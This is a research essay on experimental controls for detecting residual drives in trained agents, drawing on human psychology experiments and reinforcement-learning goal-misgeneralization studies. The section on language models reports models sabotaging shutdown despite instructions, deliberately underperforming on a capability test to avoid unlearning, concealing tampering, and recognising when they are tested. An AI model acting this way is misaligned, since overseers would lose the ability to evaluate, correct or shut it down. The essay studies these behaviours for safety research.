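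The light attracted the pigeons because it came before food, even though it had never helped them get it. An agent might be drawn to keys for the same reason. To test this, the experimenter could put a lamp beside the door in training, so that the agent always passes it shortly before reaching its goal. If the agent later detours to both lamps and useless keys, the keys' former usefulness may not be what attracts it.

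### Earning more than one can eat

In *Overearning* (2013), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested whether people go on earning after they have enough. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like wood being sawn. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 presses and others for every 120. They could then eat what they had earned, and they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers home.

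Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, so about 60% of their work was wasted. The low earners earned 2.5. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, a separate group who read a description of the study judged four to be the best number to eat. That is about what the high earners ate, so they had not simply eaten too little.

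Earning four chocolates took 80 presses at the high rate and 480 at the low rate. Judging by the averages, people pressed about 214 and 300 times. Their effort varied much less than it would have if they had stopped when they had enough, which fits the researchers' explanation that people tend to work until they are tired. The researchers call this "mindless accumulation".

Varying how much each action yields would also work with an artificial agent. Suppose its goal requires six pieces of wood. It should chop six times if each chop yields one piece and twice if each yields three. An agent that chops ten times in both cases isn't adjusting its chopping to how much wood it needs.

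A second study suggests that miscalculation explains much of the excess. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all the jokes they earned were shown within three minutes on a screen. The best number averaged 6.6, because more jokes left less time to read each one. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those who first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier. If a drive to accumulate had caused the excess, thinking about the right number should not have removed nearly all of it. For an agent, the experimenter could similarly compare a goal that specifies the amount of wood with one that leaves the agent to work out the amount.

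The results of the chocolate study may have other explanations. People could not be sure how many chocolates they would want, so it made sense to earn a few extra, though probably not six. Some may have pressed the button because they were bored with the music. Hsee accepts that the findings may not apply directly to real life.

### Paying for options and for control

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, measured whether people pay for options they never use. Each player began with $12.30 and could spend up to $2 for the ability to change a partner's earnings. In one version, each dollar spent let the player raise or lower the partner's earnings by up to $2. A player who wanted to give the partner 50 cents more needed to spend only 25 cents. If she spent a dollar, the other 75 cents bought options she didn't use. Players learned nothing new between buying and choosing, so they had no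 practical reason to keep spare options.

Players often bought more options than they used. Many also spent just as much in a second game, where they controlled only their partner's points and those points didn't affect anyone's earnings. In the game with real money, about three-quarters of the players bought power in at least two of the eleven rounds. The largest group, 37% of all players, sometimes raised their partner's earnings and sometimes lowered them.

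Players may have enjoyed using the power, not just having it. A player who spent nothing ended the round immediately, so spending money also gave players something to do. An experimenter could test an artificial agent for this by giving it the same number of moves and the same things to interact with whether or not it pays for the extra options.

To isolate the value of control, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, first found two outcomes that each participant liked equally. Participants chose how to divide points between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 and the second an amount that the experimenters varied over ten choices until the participant was indifferent. The participant then chose whether to pick between those two options for a new pair of strangers or let someone else do it. Over ten more choices, the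 experimenters varied the price of keeping control, sometimes replacing it with a bonus. Only the price or bonus could change the participant's own payment.

The statistical model is the same as the simple model of choice used earlier for keys. The price of control replaces the cost c, and the value of control for its own sake replaces the drive λ. The benefit b is zero because the person likes both outcomes equally.

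Of 1,800 participants in six countries, 1,514 had an indifference point that the experimenters could identify. Of these, 41.4% would pay to keep control, 39.8% put no value on it and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. The average value was 49.9 points, which was 2.5% of each participant's 2,000 points and worth about four pence.

Errors in the first stage can make control seem more valuable than it is. Suppose a participant values one of the two options 40 points more than the other. If the other person would pick her less preferred option half the time, she gains 20 points on average by making the choice herself, even if she doesn't care about power. The bias is the same whichever option she prefers. Gomez-Martinez and Herz therefore repeated their analyses with only the participants whose first ten choices were fully consistent.

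The same bias could affect a test in which an agent gives up reward to control which of two gates opens. Even if both routes are the same length, the agent may tend to turn left and do better on the left-hand route. The experimenter should therefore adjust the routes until the agent picks each equally often and earns the same return from both.

Earlier experiments studied decisions that also affected the decision-maker's own payoff. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found in 2014 that people valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them, especially when the stakes were high and the two people's interests were aligned. *Freedom, Power and Interference*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, reports that the 2014 study also found that attitudes to risk, an illusion of control and several other motives could not explain the effect.

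Neri and Rommeswinkel studied why people like having the right to decide. They separated freedom (influence over one's own outcome), power (influence over someone else's outcome) and non-interference (nobody else influencing one's own outcome). They measured influence by how much information a person's preferences carry about the outcome. Empowerment is a similar measure for an agent's actions. Someone who is equally likely to prefer either of two films, and always gets the preferred one, has one bit of freedom. If only one film is showing, the person has no freedom, even though nobody else is interfering.

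In one experiment, participants bid for the right to make a decision that would affect both themselves and another player. The researchers used a separate game to work out how much each person should bid because of risk alone. They found no evidence that people valued power, and people cared more about non-interference than about freedom. On this reading, people who pay to decide mainly want to stop others from deciding for them.

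In the two 2025 experiments, paying for control did nothing to stop other people from affecting the participant's own payment, so a dislike of such interference can't explain the results. In Gidseg's game, nobody else would make the choice if the player declined to buy power. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some people value power over others, but the average effect that Gomez-Martinez and Herz measured is small enough that another experiment could easily miss it.

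An experimenter can test artificial agents separately for a dislike of interference. The agent could give up some reward to control a gate that doesn't affect its return. If it declines, another agent controls the gate in some episodes, a random process controls it in others, and it stays fixed in the rest. An agent that gives up reward only when another agent would take over is responding to that agent, not simply valuing control.

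## Other explanations for persistence, and the control for each

An agent that keeps fetching a useless key may have a residual drive. It may also have missed the change of goal, repeated an old routine, picked up the key in case it was needed later, headed for a bright object, or run into the key by accident. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent, and a single pickup rate can't distinguish them. The experimenter has to find changes to the maze for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

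### A goal the agent did not use

An agent can succeed in training without using its goal at every step. In the maze where every goal lies behind the locked door, the best route to the key is the same for every goal, so the agent can ignore its goal until it is through the door. When it first gets a near goal, it may walk to the key because it never needed to check its goal that early in training.

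Robots that follow written instructions often make this kind of mistake. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They kept a familiar scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was also in view and within reach. In simulation, the arm still went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. In one example, it took the tomato sauce when the instruction named the barbecue sauce. A simpler explanation than a drive to get tomato sauce is that each familiar scene came with one usual target, so the policy could succeed by recognizing the scene.

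Two other experiments support this explanation. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% for one trained with them. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a policy with unreadable instructions completed every task in a set where the objects on the table revealed the task. In a set where ten goals shared one scene, it completed 10%, the score it would get by always pursuing the same goal. Before a key test, an experimenter should therefore train the agent on several goals in the same grid, including some that require different first moves.

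A choice between two outcomes tests whether the agent uses its goal. The experimenter puts two familiar objects at equal distances and names each as the goal in turn. Suppose an agent ignores the goal and goes to the left-hand object with probability p. It chooses correctly with probability p under one goal and 1 − p under the other, so its average score is 50% whatever p is. A score well above 50% means the agent is using the goal.

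Checking that a new goal changes the agent's behaviour is not enough, because the agent may respond to the words without pursuing the goal. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, one policy's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, yet naming another object rarely redirected the arm.

An agent can pass the choice test and still misunderstand the critical goal, especially if that goal contains a "not". The control is the neutral held-out goal described earlier, which forbids a blue key that never opened anything.

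The agent may also keep taking keys because it never learned to leave an object alone, especially if every key it met in training was worth taking. The experimenter can reward the agent in training for arriving without a ball, then put a ball in its path. For keys, the experimenter can copy the network after the main test, train the copy with a penalty for every key it takes, and see whether it learns to avoid them. The original network should not get this training, because it might remove the drive being tested.

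### Habit

An agent can keep performing a learned routine after the object involved is gone. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the arm still made the grasping motion. It also made nearly its usual movements when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters. A drive to get the bottle doesn't explain the first result, unless the policy failed to notice that the bottle was missing. In the maze, the experimenter can remove the key and see whether the agent still visits the key's usual square. The agent should be able to see from a distance that the square is empty.

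Blocking the familiar route is a better test when the key is still there, but the new route must not be much longer. On the 12 × 7 grid used earlier, with the key at (3, 7) and the near goal at (8, 4), a wall filling the first five squares of row 4 would mean the agent needs 14 steps to reach the key and 22 in total to reach the goal by way of it. An agent with no habit and no preference for keeping options open would make this trip only if its drive were above about 0.56, compared with 0.24 before. An agent with a drive of 0.3 would therefore stop fetching the key, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had only a habit.

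If the agent always walks up the left-hand edge, a shorter wall avoids this problem. Walls at (1, 4) and (2, 4) block the edge but leave an equally short route up column 3. As before, an agent with a large enough drive should take the open route, and one with a habit should stall. The experimenter should also run the blocked grid with the far goal, for which the key is useful. An agent that stalls there too can't find its way around walls, so its failure under the near goal isn't evidence of habit.

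Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of outcome devaluation for machines. They want to distinguish between two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, weak control over goal-directed actions and unusually strong habits.

The experimenter trains two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one for a long time, by rewarding certain responses to certain cues. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it is worthless. Both copies face the cues again without feedback. If a copy keeps responding, the experimenter tests whether it knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, the experimenter silences the network pathway that links a cue directly to a response and repeats the test.

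The first two rows of the table give the predictions of Schulz and Scheuber. The last row follows from the definition of a residual drive.

| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Responding continues after both | Poor | Responding continues |
| Excess habit | Responding continues only after long training | Good | Responding stops |
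| Residual drive | No firm prediction | Good | Responding continues |

If an agent knows what its response earns and keeps responding after the silencing, a drive would explain its behavior better than either alternative. The silencing matters most, because long training could strengthen a drive as well as a habit.

Language-model agents have read descriptions of habits, so they might also persist by reproducing the pattern they read about. Schulz and Scheuber control for this with a "told copy", the same model before the training, with the training history in its prompt, either described in words or given as the original examples. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of a description. If it behaves differently, and has shown in a separate task that it can use such a description, then training did something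 that the description did not.

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed this design but not run it, and they found no told copy in any of the 43 published studies they reviewed. They also point out that current networks rarely have a cue-to-response pathway that an experimenter can isolate. An experimenter could build an agent with two separate parts, but the result might not carry over to a network that learned everything together. The told copy is also imperfect evidence, because reading about a history may affect a model differently from training on it.

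### Insurance against uncertainty

gwern's prudent agent takes the key because it might turn out to be useful. The main control, described earlier, is to give the agent experience of fixed rules and then vary the chance that the goal will move behind the door. But the experimenter can't set the agent's own doubts to zero, and an agent that still has some doubt will still have a reason to take the key.

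The size of the apparent drive shows how much doubt about the goal would be needed to explain it. Measured from the start of the grid, having a key is worth at most 0.36 to an agent whose goal turns out to be behind the door. An agent that thinks this has a 5% chance should give up at most 0.018 for the key. A cost of 0.05 would stop that agent, but not one with a drive of 0.3. For insurance to explain a drive of 0.3, the agent would have to think its goal was at least 83% likely to be behind the door. An agent with that belief has misunderstood its goal, and the controls for misunderstanding should detect this.

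If the goal input also includes the reward for each goal, the experimenter can double the far goal's reward and keep the near goal's fixed. An agent that takes the key as insurance should then be willing to give up to twice as much reward to get it. A drive that doesn't depend on the current goal should stay the same. This check needs an agent that has learned to respond to the rewards in its input, which the experimenter can confirm by having it choose between two ordinary goals.

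### Attraction to a visible object

A network in a maze recognizes a yellow key by how it looks, so an apparent drive to get keys may be an attraction to anything yellow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem about 89% of the time, apparently because it responded more to colour than to shape.

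Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. To make this practical, they used small mazes in which training took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours. They also found that when the original images were shrunk to the size the agent received, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore seem to prefer the gem partly because the gem was visible more often. They redrew both objects to be visible at all times.

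The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. Changing only the seed could therefore change a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

This happens because the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either grid, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. An agent that relies on the green grid can treat a green line as the object it learned to reach. On a black background, the green line doesn't appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red goes for the yellow gem instead.

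To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and a red line. They had expected a stronger relationship, and some agents didn't fit the explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

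The simplest control for attraction is to add a useless object that is as bright and as easy to reach as the key. It should also appear in training, because unfamiliarity alone might attract or repel the agent. If the agent collects both objects equally often under the near goal, the key's former usefulness doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

Swapping the appearances of the key and the decoy is more informative, provided the agent can tell which is which. If the experimenter repaints them only at test, an agent that wants keys will go for the wrong object. One solution is to train with two objects, such as a disc and a square, and put a sign in each maze showing which one opens the door, so that the agent has to learn what each object does in that maze. At test, under the near goal, an agent with a drive for keys should go for whichever object would open the door, while an agent that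 likes discs should go for the disc regardless of the sign. If the agent goes for both, it may be attracted to anything that has ever been useful.

Experimenters should run these controls on many networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. If such an agent turns up once in 512 training runs, an experimenter who trains ten networks has a 98% chance of missing it. Someone who happened to train only that agent might wrongly think its preference was typical.

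### Random action and loss of skill

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured accidental contact by making one of two objects invisible. An agent on its way to the yellow line stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes, so they treated a score of 80% for one object, rather than 100%, as a full preference. In a test with keys, if the agent picks them up only by accident, it should pick up a key, a decoy and an invisible object on the same square equally often, and it should pick up no fewer keys when the fee rises.

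An agent that has lost skill reaches more objects by accident, because it wanders over more ground. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length to detect this. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random one took 96. An agent that takes 90 steps to reach a key is therefore probably wandering, even if it almost always reaches the key before anything else. When the test included a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill, so their choices between the objects were poor evidence of their preferences.

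An average can hide an uneven loss of skill. If an agent solves more than half of the mazes in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest until time runs out, its mean might be about 200 steps while its median is 4. The experimenter should therefore look at the two groups of episodes separately. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted CoinRun agents that died or got stuck separately from those that missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

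The episodes without a key also show whether the new goal has damaged the agent's navigation in general. If it has, the agent should do badly even in a matched maze with no key. An agent that walks straight to the near goal in that maze and detours only when a key is present has not lost its general navigation skill.

### What measurements inside the network can add

If behaviour leaves two explanations open, the experimenter can look inside the network, but this works only if the measured quantity affects what the agent does. A critic's value estimate may not. The CoinRun agent described earlier ran past the wall that its critic valued most. In a typical run reported by Langosco and colleagues, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, just before the wall, and then fell as the agent kept going.

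The robot policies show a similar gap between having information about a goal and acting on it. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in the two policies they examined, even though those policies usually reached for a different one. Finding the near goal inside a maze agent with a probe therefore doesn't rule out that the agent ignores that goal when choosing its actions.

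A probe can also respond to something other than its target. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that probes for deception often misclassified honest material, such as sarcasm or a deceptive line recited from a script. A probe for "wanting a key" might similarly respond to any scene with a key in it.

Gupta and colleagues recommend changing the suspected component and checking for a predicted change in behaviour. The experimenter should also check that other abilities stay intact, since damage to the whole network could stop the behaviour too. In the maze, the experimenter would find a pattern of activity that appears near useless keys and remove it. If the agent stops fetching useless keys but still fetches useful ones, the pattern probably contributes to a drive. If it stops fetching keys altogether, the pattern may be part of a general skill for getting keys. That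 result wouldn't rule out a drive, because a drive and a skill might use the same component.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret because, as Gupta and colleagues note, the pattern that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. They also cite work in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, since an apparent "key drive" also found there cannot come from training.

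### Unclear instructions to language models

A language model usually gets its goal as a prompt, and the prompt may have more than one reasonable reading. The model may also act out a role or follow a general tendency to finish tasks, both of which Gupta and colleagues list as alternatives to a genuine internal goal. Gerson and Aditya, two researchers who built more than 20 test environments for language models, drew up five design principles in 2026 to help with such cases:

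| Principle | Example of a problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Make the cause uncertain | A model told not to give a student the answer simply obeys | Try several models and see whether their reasoning points at once to a single cause |
| Choose surprising behaviour | A model trained to be honest reveals a company's secret | Ask whether a well-known tendency already predicts the behaviour |
| Make the user's intent clear | A model can't tell whether finishing its task or allowing a shutdown comes first | State the priorities and see whether the behaviour disappears |
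| Avoid nudges | A note suggests that the model hide a file and gives it a reason to do so | Look for text that supplies both an action and a justification |
| Make the setting realistic | A guessing game reveals where its own answer is stored | Ask whether the situation could arise outside a test |

The first two principles are for choosing cases that give researchers practice at finding motives. A test for leftover drives doesn't need surprising behaviour, and a boring explanation is a good result. The other three principles apply directly. For example, a prompt nudges the model towards buying spare computing power if it lists that power next to a command for buying it and adds that jobs sometimes run short.

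One of their cases shows how much an unclear prompt can matter. They told DeepSeek R1 that it was taking a test to decide whether it could be deployed. It then read in a file that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have to unlearn some of its abilities. R1 could score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score, so what might look like self-protection may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted.

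Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and moved the passage about the consequences to a changelog at the end of the file. The rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, and for OpenAI's o3 the same kind of change lowered it from 31.6% to zero. They conclude that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behaviour. That conclusion is strong given that the change also made the consequences less prominent and the file longer. In a companion post, they acknowledge that it is generally hard to know what a change to a prompt really changes.

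When testing for drives, it is better to clarify the goal than to forbid the behaviour. Suppose a task needs four units of storage. An experimenter can tell the model that four units are enough and that nothing follows the task, or can tell it not to take more than four. The first instruction removes the reason to take more. The second also adds a reason to stop, as a fee does, so a model with a weak drive might obey it and appear to have none.

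Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials in which a shutdown threatened to interrupt a simple task. Some models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. Ambiguity or a leftover drive could explain the sabotage, but the models also had an instrumental reason to keep running, because the task was unfinished.

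In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, adding a neutral sentence that named no action changed a model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An experimenter who adds a clarification should therefore also test a neutral sentence of similar length and form. Only a difference between their effects shows that the clarification's meaning mattered.

Another control from Aditya and Gerson would work in a resource test. In one of their environments, a model helped write a letter to investors and often disclosed that the company's product supported mass surveillance. When they replaced the surveillance document with mundane material, disclosures fell from 65% to zero. The equivalent in a resource test would be to offer the model an equally convenient item that is never useful. If the model takes that too, it may just be accepting whatever it is offered.

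The other control checks that a model understands the question. In a test of whether R1 would conceal tampering with an exam, R1 might have left the tampering out because it thought the file describing it was outside the question's scope. Aditya and Gerson changed the story so that the culprit had tampered for fun, which left R1 little reason to hide it. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. Similarly, an experimenter could ask a model in a separate run how much storage its task needs. A model that answers wrongly may take too much storage without any drive to do so.

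An experimenter who removes only one reason at a time can miss the effect of a weaker one. In the investor test, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosures only from 65% to 59%. Once other reasons for disclosure were removed, the same change lowered them from 19% to 3%. A model may likewise take spare storage both as insurance and because of a hint in the prompt. If the experimenter removes only the hint, the model may take just as much, and the hint will seem to have had no effect.

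### Patterns from training text

A language model may collect a useless key because people do so in the stories and game guides it has read, not because it was trained in settings where keys were useful. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing for this by showing the prompt to models from other developers and asking them to predict what a person and a model would do. If the predictions match the behaviour in direction and size, the experiment can't distinguish a drive from a continuation of familiar text.

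They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the size of both changes for a human reader. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no state resembling anxiety, since such a state might produce the same scores. Similarly, a correct forecast of key-collecting wouldn't rule out a drive. A wrong forecast wouldn't prove there is one either, because the forecasting models can make mistakes.

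Forecasts work only when the prompt contains whatever might have caused the behaviour. If further training might have caused it, the appropriate control is a told copy, which reads a record of the training but doesn't undergo it. For example, the experimenter could train one copy of a model on tasks where spare credits help, then give another copy the record of those tasks. If both copies hoard credits when credits are useless, reading the record is enough to produce the hoarding.

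Even if a told copy doesn't hoard, learning from text could still explain the trained model's behaviour in one way. Rewards might have strengthened a character that the model learned from stories, such as a miser. Schulz and Scheuber's control is to tell an untrained copy to play the character and compare its behaviour with the trained model's. Another control is to remove the internal feature linked to the character and see whether the behaviour remains. Agents that have never learned from text, such as most maze networks, need none of these controls.

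### Awareness of being tested

Language models can often recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the models would have ranked the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also reason that a tester would not put a key in a room for no purpose, and so fetch the key in case it is needed.

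A model may recognize a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing such statements in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. An experimenter therefore can't assume that awareness has no effect on the results, or that it fully explains them.

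Aditya and Gerson found nearly identical behaviour in runs where a model mentioned that it might be in a test and runs where it did not. They distinguish a model that only notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve this, since the question may prompt the recognition.

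A better control is to vary how much the task looks like a test. The experimenter can write one version as an obvious puzzle and another as ordinary office work, with the same useless resource in both. If the model collects the resource only in the puzzle, the setting is part of the explanation. If it collects just as much in both, awareness of being tested is a less likely cause, though a capable model may recognize both as tests.

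In the table below, the predictions are results that would favour each explanation over a residual drive.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unread or misunderstood goal | The agent also fails neutral goals, or scores about 50% when the goal names one of two objects | Neutral held-out goals; a choice between two outcomes; a reward for leaving an object alone |
| Habit | The agent visits the empty square or stalls at a blocked corridor | Remove the key; block the usual route and leave an equally short one open |
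| Insurance | Pickups fall with the chance that the key will help, and a small fee stops them | Use fixed, familiar rules; vary the chance and the fee |
| Attraction to a visible object | The agent takes an equally bright decoy as often, or follows a colour or shape whatever the object does | Add a familiar decoy; swap appearances and mark which object opens the door; train with many seeds |
| Random action | The agent crosses the key's square as often when the key is invisible or absent | Measure contact in a matched maze |
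| General loss of skill | Episodes are long and often fail, even without a key | Compare episode length and success with those of trained and random agents |
| Ambiguous instructions | The behaviour disappears when the prompt makes clear how much is enough | Clarify without forbidding; compare with a neutral edit; check understanding separately |
| Patterns from training text | Other models predict the behaviour, or a told copy shows it too | Use forecasts for behaviour caused by a prompt and a told copy for behaviour caused by training |
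| Awareness of being tested | The behaviour changes with signs that the task is a test | Compare an obvious test with a realistic version of the same task |

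## Results from agents trained by reinforcement learning

A search of work up to December 2026 found no experiment that gives an agent trained by reinforcement learning the full test, in which a held-out goal makes gathering or exploring useless or costly. The closest experiments keep the reward rule the same and change something else, such as the supply of a resource or the length of an episode. Their agents don't take a goal as an input, so they have to work out from what they see that the resource has become useless.

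### Surplus keys

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Matthew Barnett had the idea in 2019 of training an agent where keys are scarce and testing it where they are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues did this by adapting Heist, a maze game in the Procgen collection, into a game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

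In the test levels, the agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Collecting the extra keys delayed opening the last chest and so lowered the discounted return. Occasionally the agent headed for the pictures of the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

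Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several training runs, but give no counts of the keys collected. Their appendix plots only the average return, which was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. Part of this gap could come from surplus keys, the episodes lost to the pictures, or a difference in how many chests the agent could open.

Counts would help because an agent with no preference for keys would also collect many of them. If an agent visits keys and chests in random order, and there are twice as many keys as chests, the last object is a chest in a third of levels, and in those levels the agent has already collected every key. The share is somewhat higher if the agent sometimes reaches a chest before it has a key. "Routinely" presumably means more often than this, but the paper gives no figure to compare.

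Because discounting was so weak, a detour barely reduced the agent's return. An agent that acted as if each key were worth just over a hundredth of a chest would make a ten-step detour for a surplus key, so if there was a drive to collect keys, it could have been this weak or much stronger.

The experiment also doesn't show that the agent had a drive. Every key in training could open a chest, so collecting every key was a good rule. To do better at test, the agent would have had to compare the number of keys it held with the number of closed chests, which it had no reason to learn in training. The pictures suggest another explanation, that the agent was attracted to anything that looks like a key. A drive to have keys would have given it no reason to chase pictures of keys it already had.

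### Counting the keys an agent carries

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains the closest replication, a similar game on a 13-by-13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent saw the whole grid and its own inventory. An episode ended when the agent had opened as many chests as the level allowed, or after 128 steps. This time limit could make collecting surplus keys reduce the agent's reward more than in the original, because an agent that runs out of time gets no reward for any chest it hasn't opened.

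The researchers calculated the best possible return for each level by checking every useful order of collection. When keys are scarce, the agent has three usable keys and can open three of the ten chests. There are 6 ways to order the keys, 720 ways to choose and order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest, for a total of 21,600 sequences. The calculation matters because picking up several keys early can be efficient, and all ten keys might lie on the shortest route through the chests.

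Agents trained almost entirely on levels with scarce keys did badly when keys were plentiful, although they still did well on levels like those in training. To check whether the agents were collecting too many keys or getting lost, the researchers measured the average number of keys each agent carried. No test level had more than three chests, so they took an average above three as a sign of excess. Agents carried more keys where their return fell, which supports the explanation that they were collecting too many.

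This is better evidence than the original provides. But an agent would also carry about three keys on average if it visited the ten keys and three chests in random order, with equal distances between them. An average slightly above three could therefore come from an agent attracted equally to keys and chests. The researchers plot the averages but don't state them in the text. Adding a useless object as common as the keys would help show whether the agent was drawn to keys in particular.

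### Shields after the monsters are gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied a resource that becomes useless partway through an episode. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster. If the agent is carrying a shield when a monster reaches it, the shield and the monster disappear and the agent loses no points. Picking up a shield earns no reward.

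The agent can't outrun monsters for long, because they chase it and have a 20% chance each turn of moving twice. The best strategy is therefore to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. The agent sees the whole grid and how many shields it holds, so it has the information it needs to switch.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten networks for each length. Each network trained for at least three billion steps. For each length, they discarded the best and worst networks and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them.

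In the longer test episodes, the agents trained on 25-step episodes often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields at roughly the same rate as a random agent. Shah and colleagues show the totals only in a graph, without exact figures.

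The agents trained on 25 steps favored shields too much, but they also ate apples. Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. In videos on the companion website to *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained on 25 steps doesn't switch completely to apples, while one trained on 100 steps switches almost entirely. The researchers selected these videos by hand but also provide randomly chosen ones.

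For another experiment, on chopping trees, Shah and colleagues used a scale that would make a partial excess easier to report. Applied to shields, it would be

score = (agent − random) / (greedy − random)

where each term is the number of shields collected after the last monster has gone, and the greedy agent does nothing but collect them. If a random agent collects 4, a greedy one 20 and the trained agent 10, the score is 6/16, or about 0.38. An agent walking purposefully between apples covers more ground than a random one, however, so running the trained agent with invisible shields would give a better base rate.

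### A drive, a habit or a poorly learned condition

The simplest explanation for the extra shields is that the agents learned the condition poorly. They needed to learn "collect shields if there are monsters", but the "if" clause rarely mattered in episodes of 25 steps, so a network could do well in training by collecting shields in almost every situation. A drive to get shields or a habit triggered by seeing one would also produce the excess. Caution would too, since an agent that has rarely seen a grid without monsters has little basis for expecting them to stay away.

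Further tests on the same networks could narrow this down. The experimenter could start episodes with zero to five monsters and count how many shields the agent picks up. If the agent hasn't learned the condition well, it might collect gradually fewer shields as the number of monsters falls, but still collect some at zero. A fixed drive would add the same attraction to shields however many monsters there were. The comparison isn't decisive, because a network that ignores the monsters would also show no decline.

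The inventory limit provides another way to test why an agent collects shields. An agent can hold at most ten, so an eleventh gives no extra protection. An agent that collects shields as insurance, or because it values having them, should stop seeking them once it has ten. One that still takes detours to step on shields is more likely responding to the sight of them. The agent would need enough experience to learn the limit, which episodes of 25 steps may not provide.

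The case for a poorly learned condition is even stronger in Keys and Chests, because the agents in Monster Gridworld at least had occasional chances to learn that shields could be useless. The Keys and Chests agents only occasionally tried to collect the pictures of keys, so those attempts can't explain every surplus key.

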